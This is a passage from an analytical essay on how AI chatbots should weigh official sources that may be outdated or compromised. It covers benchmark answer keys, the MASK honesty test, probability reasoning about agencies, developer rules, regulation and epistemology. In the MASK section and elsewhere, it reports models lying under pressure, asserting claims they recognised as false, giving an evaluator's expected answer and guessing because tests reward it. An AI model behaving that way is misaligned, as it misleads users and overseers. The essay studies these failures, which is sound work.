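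When Haas and colleagues cleaned up the SimpleQA test, they found source links that no longer worked or led to irrelevant pages. They also removed 809 questions, 30% of those remaining at that stage, because the linked publishers restrict how AI companies use their sites. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts that may appear on only a few websites, so the cleaned test can't measure how well models know many of the facts those publishers report.

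Updating a key from its source is therefore a good remedy for only one of these four faults.

| Fault in the key | Example | Effect of updating it from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | China as the most populous country | Corrects the key |
| Wrong from the start | A writer misread a page | Corrects a copying error, but not an error in the source |
| Contested | The date of Nixon's retirement | Leaves the conflict in place |
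| Source has degraded | The CDC on vaccines and autism | Can replace a true answer with a false or misleading one |

First estimates of US job growth fall between the first two rows, because an estimate can be the agency's latest figure and still be wrong about that month's job growth from the day it is published.

### Testing honesty without an answer key

One reply to all this is that developers should test whether a model states what it believes, since they can't hold a model responsible for every change in the world. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with 1,500 examples, each built around a statement such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by having it write for an organization that would benefit from a different figure. Separate neutral prompts ask for the same fact without the pressure. The test then compares the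 two answers:

lie: statement under pressure ≠ belief stated without pressure

inaccuracy: belief stated without pressure ≠ answer key

MASK's answer key is used to score accuracy, not honesty. Suppose a model answers neutral prompts by saying that the poverty rate was 12%, and repeats 12% under pressure. It is honest by MASK's definition, even though the key lists 11.4%. If the government revised the rate to 12% and the key were updated, the model's accuracy score would improve, but its honesty score would stay the same.

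MASK's key shows why this separation is useful. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers, and a person searched Google only when the two models disagreed. If both models had learned the same error, that error would have entered the key unchecked. It could then distort the accuracy scores, but not the comparison between a model's two answers, which doesn't use the key.

The researchers tested 30 models and found that greater factual accuracy did not make them more honest. GPT-4o's beliefs were accurate in 79% of the examples, but it lied in 45%. The much smaller Llama 2 7B was accurate in only 34% and lied in 22%. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (0.87) and a negative one with honesty (−0.60). The negative correlation arises partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, and MASK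 doesn't count those cases as lies. When the researchers excluded those cases, the correlation was weaker but still negative.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers raise it. Llama 2 7B scored 78.5%, although it plainly stated its belief in only 27.5% of the examples. The rest of its score comes from examples in which it avoided the question or had no stable belief. A model that refused every request would score 100%, as it would for truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

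### The difficulty of finding out what a model believes

MASK defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie. The testers ask for the fact three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no statements. If the answers conflict, the testers record that the model has no belief. This is a reasonable practical definition. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often.

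Consistent answers don't prove that the model believes them, though. A model that had learned to predict its evaluator, as Friedl and colleagues describe, would give the official answer to every neutral prompt. MASK would then record that answer as the model's belief and score the model as honest, even if it believed something else.

The researchers checked in two other ways whether MASK was measuring lies. They asked GPT-4o afterward, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 84% of the cases classified as honest or lying. The researchers also labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86% of them. These checks are encouraging, but the second implies that about one result in seven may be wrong.

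A model's written reasoning can provide better evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model had become more willing to follow instructions to write, for example, that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognized in its reasoning that the claims were false but went along because it judged them "low-harm", which is clear evidence that it contradicted what it took to be true.

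Such answers may not all be lies. A lie is intended to make somebody believe a falsehood, and a person who asks for a story about alien pyramid builders may just want a story. MASK uses realistic scenarios, such as press statements, designed to involve that intention, but it doesn't check for it in each answer.

Even MASK's honesty score depends slightly on facts staying the same. Every pressure prompt pushes the model toward something that was false when the researchers wrote the prompt. If the fact has since changed, the prompt may push an up-to-date model toward the truth. The model can then give the same answer with and without the pressure prompt, and MASK will score it as honest even though it was under no pressure to lie. An old version of the test would therefore become easier, but it wouldn't score an honest answer as a lie.

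MASK also avoids subjective and widely debated facts, so it doesn't test how a model handles an official claim that experts reject. A developer who wants to know whether users get true answers still needs an answer key, because an honest model can be wrong.

### Dated keys and live tests

Keeping the old tests current would take fairly little work. The five tests that Jiang and colleagues examined contain about 1,900 time-sensitive questions. At five minutes per question, one person could check them in about four weeks. Nobody has done this systematically, although Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

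A dated key would record when each answer became true, when it stopped being true and when somebody last checked it. A grader could then tell outdated answers from invented ones. In the ten-question example, the grader would mark the outdated model's three old answers as outdated, which would suggest that the model needs newer training text or a search tool. The up-to-date model would get credit for both of its current answers. If the testers had saved the models' answers, they could correct the scores without rerunning the test.

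Dates also allow a test to include the questions that SimpleQA's rule excludes. If a question asks who held an office on 1 March 2024, the correct answer will stay the same unless the record was wrong. SimpleQA's designers found such wording contrived, and dated questions do test something different from undated ones. Users usually want to know who holds the office now, so a model that knows the history but names a former holder as the current one would do well on dated questions and still mislead them.

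Live tests use questions about the present, and their questions or answers keep changing. *When Benchmarks Age* names two, RealTimeQA and FreshQA. Stanford researchers ran a live test for two weeks, writing 150 questions a day from BBC reporting. A model can't pass such a test with old knowledge, and the answer key has little time to go out of date.

Writing tests from current news has drawbacks. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, because one month's questions may be harder. Testers can solve this by also giving each month's questions to the same older model, as long as its developer still offers it. An answer key based on the day's news may also contain errors that haven't been corrected yet. If the BBC gets a detail wrong in the morning and corrects it that evening, a test written at noon will mark the true answer wrong.

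FreshQA relies on web search to keep its answers current, so it can also pick up errors from a source that has become less reliable. A dated answer key with a saved copy of each source offers more protection, because a checker can compare, for example, the CDC's page from before 19 November 2025 with the version that replaced it. The copies would show that the agency had changed its position, but the checker would still have to read the studies to decide which version was right.

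## What a model should say when an official source is in doubt

A chatbot can rarely repeat an agency's work before answering a question, so it has to decide how far to trust the agency's statement. This is usually easy, because most official statements are sound and undisputed. When there is a real reason for doubt, the chatbot can respond in several ways, each of which can mislead the user in some circumstances. Developers and governments have written rules about how models should handle facts, but only some of those rules cover official sources that may be wrong.

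### Five answers about a city's tap water

Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river upstream of a city. The next day the state's environment agency announces that the city's tap water is safe. Reporters have found that the governor, who faces an election, now reviews the agency's announcements before they go out. A resident asks a chatbot whether the water is safe to drink.

| Response | What the chatbot might answer |
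|---|---|
| Defer to the agency | "Yes, the tap water is safe." |
| Attribute the claim | "The state environment agency says the tap water is safe." |
| Discount the claim | "It is probably safe, but the governor's office reviewed the announcement." |
| Turn to other sources | "A university laboratory tested six taps and found solvent in two." |
| Abstain | "Nobody has established yet whether the water is safe." |

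A model should defer to official agencies on most questions, because an agency with laboratories and trained staff will usually be right more often than a chatbot that second-guesses it. But a model that simply defers will repeat the agency's errors. It will also hide that its answer rests on one source, so a resident who reads "yes" won't know that anyone doubts the announcement.

Attributing a claim to an agency is accurate if the agency made the claim, but it can mislead in two opposite ways. A user may take the attribution as an endorsement, because people who pass on a claim normally mention any reason they have to doubt it. Attribution can also make a settled fact sound like one agency's opinion, as in "according to NASA, the Earth orbits the Sun." Attribution alone is enough when the user asks for the agency's position.

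Discounting a claim means trusting it less because you doubt its source. A model that does this misleads people if its doubts are unfounded or its answer is too vague to use. For example, "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 95%, and a parent mixing baby formula needs a more precise answer.

The best remedy is often to consult other sources that gathered their own evidence, such as a laboratory that took its own samples. Ten news sites that copied the agency's press release add nothing. A chatbot can also end up relying on a less reliable source than the agency, such as a page from a company that sells water filters.

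A model is right to abstain when nobody has the facts, as with the US unemployment rate for October 2025. When evidence exists, saying that "nobody has established" whether the water is safe is misleading, because this is a claim about the evidence and the resident may conclude that nobody has tested the water. A bare refusal makes no such claim, but it doesn't help the resident decide what to drink.

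A good answer will often combine several of the five. In about three sentences, the chatbot could report the agency's announcement, mention the governor's review, give the laboratory's result and suggest bottled water until someone explains the conflict.

### How much an official statement is worth

A statement is evidence for a claim only so far as the speaker is more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula is the one that showed what a particle of gunshot residue was worth in Barry George's case:

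odds after = odds before × P(statement | claim is true) / P(statement | claim is false)

Suppose four out of five comparable spills left tap water safe. Before the agency announces anything, the odds that the water is safe are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An independent agency would declare safe water safe 90% of the time, and unsafe water safe 5% of the time because tests sometimes miss a contaminant. An announcement that the water is safe therefore multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18, raising them to 72 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

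An agency that takes orders from the governor would make the same announcement 90% of the time whether or not the water is safe. The ratio is 1, so the announcement adds no information and the probability stays at 80%.

The chatbot doesn't know which kind of agency it is dealing with. If it treats the two kinds as equally likely, the probability of the announcement when the water is unsafe is the average of 5% and 90%, or 47.5%. The announcement is then about 1.9 times as likely when the water is safe as when it is unsafe, so the odds that the water is safe become 7.6 to 1, or about 88%. This is slightly below the midpoint between 99% and 80% because the announcement also raises the chance that the agency is under orders from 50% to 55%. An agency under orders is more likely to declare the water safe.

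| Chance, before the announcement, that the agency is under orders | Confidence that the water is safe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% |

The chatbot's confidence that the water is safe never falls below 80%, because a worthless statement would leave it unchanged. It would be a mistake to treat the announcement as a sign of danger unless the agency were more likely to call the water safe when it wasn't than when it was. People who distrust an institution often don't check whether this is so, and start to believe the opposite of whatever it announces.

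When an agency under pressure to reassure people reports bad news, it can deserve more belief than an independent one. For example, an independent agency that always announces a result might report contamination 95% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it isn't, a ratio of 9.5. A pressured agency might report contamination only 60% of the time when it is present, but just 2% of the time when it isn't. That ratio is 30, so its report is about three times as strong as evidence of contamination.

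Doubts about an agency matter most when another source disagrees with it. Suppose a university laboratory that is as reliable as an independent agency reports contamination. If the chatbot treated the state agency as certainly independent, its confidence that the water is safe falls from 99% to 88%. If it gave the agency an even chance of being under orders, its confidence falls from 88% to 44%. Doubt about the agency lowered the chatbot's confidence by about 10 percentage points before the laboratory's report, but lowers it by 44 afterward, which changes the answer from "probably safe" to "possibly not". The calculation assumes that the laboratory's mistakes are unrelated to the agency's, so it wouldn't apply if both had tested the same mislabeled samples.

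No chatbot has exact figures like these. It could estimate an agency's reliability from how often later evidence confirmed its statements, but that record may come from before the governor took control. The starting odds can also depend on the agency. If the only evidence that earlier spills were harmless is that this agency declared them harmless, the chatbot is counting the agency's word twice. Rough figures are still useful because some errors in them barely change the result. Doubling the independent agency's error rate from 5% to 10% lowers the 99% only to 97%, so the chatbot should focus on finding out whether the agency is still independent.

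How confident a chatbot should be before it gives a plain "yes" depends on the cost of being wrong. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, answering is better on average only when

probability of being right > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for a plain "yes" is 50%. If a wrong answer about drinking water does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%, so the chatbot can say "yes" at 99% but not at 88%. Below the threshold, it can still give the evidence and its estimate.

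### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even if the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". An official statement therefore doesn't settle a question of fact, and Claude may discount it. But the constitution doesn't tell Claude to ignore agencies, whose statements are often the best evidence there is.

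Askell and Carlsmith say Claude shouldn't create a false impression through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, so it shouldn't attribute a claim to an agency without mentioning strong reasons to doubt it. They also consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and call this "epistemic cowardice". A chatbot that declined every question about vaccines because the subject is political would be doing this.

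Askell and Carlsmith's example of tarot cards helps show when attribution is enough. If a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot works, because both understand that the question is about the card's meaning within tarot. By the same reasoning, a user who asks only for the CDC's current position on vaccines and autism should get that position. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should take more care when an answer within such a framework could do harm, as with alternative medicine. This user should therefore probably also hear that the studies contradict the CDC.

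*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. When an official claim is in doubt, objectivity rules out siding with an agency just because it is official, or against it because the user dislikes the government, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give the agency's word.

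In the more detailed version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". That works well for vaccines, where a large body of research exists outside the agency, but it helps less with last month's job growth, because nobody outside BLS has a comparable survey. OpenAI also warned that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda", which is close to Anthropic's view of evasive answers.

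Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older wording is still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is an agency that was reliable last year but may not be now, and a worked example of it would help the model more than another general statement about objectivity.

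The new Model Spec also warns against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". This passage is about a model that decides what people really want, so it isn't an argument for deferring to officials. Telling a resident that a laboratory found solvent in the water helps the resident make a choice without overruling any.

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change some of these defaults. Under Anthropic's rules, a health ministry could have a Claude chatbot decline questions about vaccines, but couldn't have it give false information that might deceive users or endanger their health. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a developer explicitly instruct a model to override the default against lying, although the company's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company also has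 specialized models that don't fully fit it. So a person using a government chatbot may not know which rules apply to it.

### Rules from the US and Chinese governments

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its truth-seeking principle requires them to be truthful when users ask for facts, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A separate principle requires ideological neutrality, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas to keep out.

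Neither principle requires a model to agree with the government. Taken literally, the order means a federal chatbot should tell users when research contradicts an agency's page. The answers America.gov gave about the 2020 election on the site's first morning fit the truth-seeking principle well, but its later reply that election results were "political commentary" is much harder to reconcile with that principle.

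The order is weak on enforcement because it doesn't define reliable information and the agency that buys a model judges whether it complies. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect documents from the vendor, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the rules. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't fix a violation, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

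An agency whose own claim is in doubt could therefore be the customer that decides whether a model was truthful in contradicting it. A vendor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to make its model defer to the agency or decline to answer. The order doesn't call for this, but vendors may do it anyway.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of public AI services to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. This is more realistic than an earlier draft, which required the output to be true and accurate, because no provider can guarantee that every answer is true. The content must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not, among other things, incite people to subvert state power or harm the country's image.

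A 2024 technical document, which has since become the basis for a national standard, turns these rules into tests. Providers keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They keep another list of at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A provider therefore can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

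On most questions, a Chinese provider can satisfy the rules on accuracy and on politics with the same answer. But if an official claim is both doubtful and politically sensitive, a model that gives it less weight may put its provider at risk, even if the model is right. Deferring to the claim or refusing to answer is safer for the provider. Other sources are also harder to consult because China blocks many foreign news sites.

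China's youth unemployment rate is a mild example. The statistics bureau stopped publishing it in August 2023, after it had reached a record 21.3% in June. The bureau resumed with a rate of 14.9% for December, using a new method that leaves out students. A truthful answer would give both numbers and explain why they aren't directly comparable. The measures don't plainly forbid that answer, but the provider has to guess how a regulator would see it.

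### Outside bodies that judge truthfulness

When companies write their own rules, they are left to judge their own models. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed standards that outsiders could enforce. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. They preferred this standard to a ban on lying because an evaluator can apply it without finding out what the system believes or intends.

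The feasibility test divides responsibility sensibly between a model and its sources. If a chatbot repeats the environment agency's announcement before anyone has reported the governor's involvement or tested the water independently, the statement may be false but it isn't negligent. If the chatbot repeats it a week later, when a simple search would bring up the laboratory's results, the statement probably is negligent. What counts as feasible will also change as models improve. Failing to check a second source is hard to excuse now that models can search, though it was hard to avoid before.

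Evans and colleagues proposed that institutions evaluate AI systems before and after release. An evaluator could test and certify a new model, and a separate body could rule on complaints about particular statements. To establish what is true, both would often consult the same agencies, courts and journals as the models. An evaluator that treated the state agency's statements as final would judge the chatbot's correct warning about the water to be false.

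The paper's main concern is that political interests could capture the evaluators and use truthfulness standards for censorship and propaganda. This could do more damage than the capture of a single agency. A chatbot can check an agency's claims against other sources, but a captured evaluator could penalize every model that did so. Developers would also train their models to pass the evaluation, which can teach a model to give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess, as Friedl and colleagues showed for mistaken evaluators.

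A body that judged truthfulness might reduce this risk by working as courts do, publishing its reasons, hearing both sides and allowing appeals. Several competing bodies would also be harder for any one group to control than a single body. Each could rule only on clear cases and leave a claim alone when competent experts disagree. These measures would make such bodies slower and less powerful, which is probably acceptable, though they would then be of little use during a spill or an election.

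### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) take a legal approach to careless speech in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* Careless speech is their term for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but they argue that many of them, over years, could wear down science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies need.

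"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, which apply to particular sectors. The paper proposes that lawmakers create a broader duty for companies that provide language models, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. Companies would have to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew one of the proposals the paper examined, an EU directive on liability for AI.

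They also draw on a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but had to act once it learned that a suggestion unlawfully harmed someone. A similar rule might suit doubtful official sources. A provider wouldn't be liable for repeating an agency's statement in good faith, but would have to recheck it after receiving credible evidence that it was false.

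A legal duty of truthfulness could make models more deferential to official sources. If a user sues over a false answer, a provider can easily explain to a judge that it repeated the health agency's advice. Saying it had judged the agency to be wrong is riskier, even if that judgment was reasonable, so company lawyers would probably advise following official sources. The law would then do the least for truthfulness where the agencies are unreliable. Lawmakers could avoid this by making liability depend on whether the provider weighed the available evidence with reasonable care, and by not treating reliance on an official source as a complete defense.

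### Who decides that a source has degraded

An AI company has no public mandate to rule that a national health agency has become unreliable. Its own interests may also make it too lenient toward a government that buys its models or too harsh toward a regulator it is fighting.

But any answer the model gives depends on a judgment about whether the agency is still reliable, since even deferring to the agency assumes that it is. The company can only choose whether to base that judgment on evidence that others can examine.

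Most of the useful evidence concerns how the agency reached its statement. An outsider can often find out whether the agency's own scientists or statisticians took part, whether they followed a method published beforehand, and whether people with separate data agree. In Argentina, for example, people used supermarket prices and provincial statistics to show that the official inflation rate was wrong. Askell and Carlsmith list similar questions, about fair process, accountability and openness, for deciding whether someone is using power legitimately. They had coups and rigged elections in mind, but the questions suit a statistical agency fairly well.

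A model can also rely on some of an agency's pages and not others, as ChatGPT apparently did when it cited the CDC on measles doses. Developers could publish the subjects on which they have told their models to treat an official source with caution, along with the reasons and the date. They would still have a great deal of influence, but the agency, researchers and users could see what they had decided and argue with it.

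### One mistake repeated to millions of people

A doctor who wrongly distrusts an agency may mislead a few hundred patients, while a popular chatbot with the same mistaken view could mislead everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 doctors each misjudge a source 10% of the time, independently of one another. Usually about 100 are wrong and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 instead rely on one chatbot that is wrong equally often, the average number of mistakes is the same, but 10% of the time every doctor is wrong and none can correct the others.

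Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks to a very large number of people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. They want Claude to favor answers that help people weigh evidence, and to avoid making everyone think alike. They add that Claude can still say that some things are false.

Deference has the same problem of scale, though. If every chatbot follows one agency, the agency's mistakes reach all their users at once, and switching to a competing product won't help. A chatbot's large audience is therefore a reason to prefer answers that do less damage when they are wrong. A resident can notice a mistake if the answer gives both the laboratory's result and the agency's announcement instead of a plain "yes" or "no". OpenAI's new Model Spec also supports this approach. According to Newsroom America, its value of human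 agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

### Accusations from both parties

Trump and some of his critics have suspected the Bureau of Labor Statistics of skewing its figures, without good evidence. If models discounted a source whenever enough people accused it, any well-organized campaign could make them distrust a statistic it disliked.

The discounting rule protects against this, because it applies to accusations too. If a politician would call embarrassing figures rigged 90% of the time, whether or not anyone rigged them, the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change a model's confidence in the figures. Ten thousand posts repeating the accusation shouldn't change it either, although the laboratory results on repetition suggest that this may be hard for models to learn. But if a senior statistician resigns and describes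 an order to change a number, the model should become less confident, because that would rarely happen at an honest agency.

A developer could also build partisan distrust into a model on purpose. To test for this, testers could describe an invented agency that changed a statistic after pressure from a president, keeping the evidence the same and varying only the president's party. A fair model should discount the statistic equally whichever party the president belongs to. Testers could vary the user's politics in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 rules already barred the model from changing the facts in an answer because of how a user phrases the question, so users who despise the CDC should get the same account of the studies as users who admire it.

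### Too much distrust

Most official statements are sound, so even a careful model will raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 agencies has lost its independence, and a model flags 90% of those agencies but also 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 agencies, it will flag 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so roughly 85% of its flags will be mistaken.

A model that stopped believing any agency it suspected would therefore lose far more good information than bad. The discounting rule makes a much smaller adjustment. A suspected agency has only about a 15% chance of having lost its independence, which lowers the model's confidence in the tap water example from 99% to 95%. The model would still tell the resident that the water is very probably safe, and 95% is above the 90% threshold for a plain "yes".

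Someone who hears a warning about one official page may stop trusting the agency altogether. To limit this, a chatbot that tells a parent that studies contradict the CDC's page on autism can add that strong evidence supports the agency's advice on measles doses.

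## Does truthfulness belong to the model or to its sources?

A model's accuracy can fall because an agency loses staff or a government rewrites a web page, even though nobody has changed the model. This suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Models don't observe most of what they assert about society.
2. Whether those assertions are true therefore depends on what other people report.
3. Anything that varies with a model's surroundings while the model stays the same is not a property of the model alone.

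If all three hold, truthfulness is not a property of the model alone. The strong claim, that truthfulness belongs to the information ecosystem and not to the model, would also require showing that the model contributes nothing of its own.

### Relying on other people's evidence

People don't observe most of what they believe either. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He had no evidence for either, but he had good reasons to think that somebody else had good reasons to believe them. He argues that this is enough to make a belief rational, because nobody has the time or talent to check everything.

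Reasons like these concern the expert's competence, so they add no evidence for the claim itself. A chain of people who each trust the next supports a claim only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot reports the US unemployment rate, it relies on a news story, which relies on a press release, which relies on statisticians, who rely on interviewers. No one in this chain has the evidence for October 2025, because the interviews never took place.

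Sometimes nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no single member does. The second option resembles the strong claim about truthfulness, but it doesn't make the members interchangeable, because a careless physicist could still have spoiled the result.

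A chatbot fits the layperson's role awkwardly, because a layperson needs reasons to trust the expert. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits what people have told each other, but becomes neither a normal listener who trusts nor a speaker who takes responsibility. The paper predicts that training preserves general patterns of language more consistently than who made a claim or what counts against it. If that is right, a model answering from memory may repeat an agency's figure after losing the information needed to judge the agency, while a model that retrieves the page at least has the agency's name.

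Hardwig also allows laypeople to reject an expert who is biased, lying or giving in to pressure. He notes that such objections matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. Similarly, a model that can read and assess the studies on vaccines and autism has less need to work out why the CDC changed its page.

### What a model can check for itself

The premise that models don't observe society has exceptions, and they are growing. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification from testimony. Anyone with the right skills can verify a mathematical proof by inspecting it, whoever wrote it. With testimony, the source matters because the listener can't inspect the basis for the claim. Models can now verify a good deal by calculating, running code, checking proofs and analyzing raw data.

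Raw data brings a model closer to the facts, but the model usually still relies on what other people report. Given the anonymized interview records, a model could calculate the unemployment rate itself, which would protect it from an arithmetic mistake or a misleading press release. It would still depend on the interviewers and the people who answered them. Collecting supermarket prices from the web, as Alberto Cavallo did in Argentina, comes closer to observation, although the shops still report their own prices. When a court creates a fact, such as a conviction, a model has to rely on the court's record.

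Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that people and models differ more deeply, because human judgment is part of a loop with perception, memory and "a world that can push back". *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that this compares a complete person, including their body, history and ties to institutions, to a model considered without its training, search tools, users and the organizations that deploy it.

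The objection is fair, since a chatbot that runs code gets an error message when the code fails. But on a question such as how many people are out of work, most of what could correct a chatbot is more text by other people. The same is true of most facts about society, and the premise is limited to those, so it still holds.

### Errors that don't come from the sources

The next premise, that the truth of a model's assertions depends on other people's reports, needs rewording. Whether 4.0% is the correct unemployment rate depends on the labor market. Reports are one of the things that affect whether a model gives the correct rate.

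In a May 2025 test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. Models struggle to count letters because they receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. The question contained everything needed to answer it, so no institution could have been at fault. The comparison between the two models is also some evidence that models with similar training data can differ in accuracy, though the researchers only assume that the data were similar.

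Models can also make factual errors when every sentence in their training text is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is the claim that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can work out from other sentences that 572 < 120,523, but not whether the woman had the sandwich.

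The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the lunch reports in a model's training text describe lunches mentioned only once, about 20% of true lunch reports in future text will describe lunches that are not in the training text.

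A base model, which has learned only to predict text, is trained to match the proportions of real text. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it does so, a different sense of the word from matching stated confidence to accuracy. About 20% of a calibrated base model's lunch reports will therefore describe lunches that aren't in its training text. Nearly all of these reports will be false, because the model can't distinguish real lunches from imaginary ones there, and vastly more are imaginary.

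Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ q − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and q is the share of them whose question no other example answers. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, even though its training text contained no mistakes.

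The 2023 bound would have been no use here because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so the bound loses 82 percentage points. A follow-up paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that another version of the bound also becomes vacuous if the training text is too large compared with the number of statements missing from it.

Given these results, the amount of reporting matters as well as its accuracy. Thousands of pages repeat the national unemployment rate, but perhaps only one reports how a town council voted on a new road. If a town has two newspapers and one closes, many facts that used to appear twice will appear only once. The theory implies that a base model would then make more errors about the town, even if the remaining newspaper never made any.

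The theory doesn't explain every fabrication. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogs, reference lists and their authors' websites, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make up references to them. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Most court decisions that lawyers cite also appear in many documents, so a shortage of sources probably doesn't explain the fake cases in legal filings.

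The bounds also apply only to base models, and companies train their chatbots further. A program that answered some questions from a fixed list or with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to all others, would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues attribute the inventions that survive further training to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. They propose that each question tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and how many points it will lose for a wrong answer.

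Some untruthful answers therefore come from a developer's decision about what to reward, rather than from failings in the institutions or in the model's abilities. Similarly, America.gov's refusals probably came from decisions about how to run the service.

### Real barns among fake ones

The last premise concerns things that change with a model's surroundings. An example in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) shows that a person's knowledge can also change with their surroundings. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, pointing out cows, tractors and silos. He sees a barn in good light and says "That's a barn." He is right, and most people would say he knows it's a barn.

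Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to be looking at a real barn. His belief is still true and his evidence is the same, but most people no longer want to say that he knows it is a barn. Goldman argues that a person knows something only if he can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Fake barns were always possible, but they are a relevant alternative here only because the district contains them.

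StateGlobe's invented statistics are a bit like those barn fronts. If a chatbot finds a genuine figure about online shopping but would just as readily have used an invented one, it is right by luck. Its answer is still truthful, but the effect of luck becomes clear over many answers. If nine in ten of the barns along the road are fake and Henry calls them all barns, he will be right 10% of the time. In an ordinary district he would be right nearly always, even though his eyesight and knowledge of barns would be the same.

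Henry could, however, stop the car and walk around the building. Two drivers in the same district can differ in how often they are right, just as two chatbots can differ in whether they look for the survey behind a statistic.

Goldman doesn't settle which alternatives are relevant. He asks, for example, whether Henry should have to rule out a fake barn if the only fakes are in Sweden. Similarly, a chatbot can't investigate every figure just because someone has published false ones somewhere, but it should probably check more carefully on topics where false figures are common.

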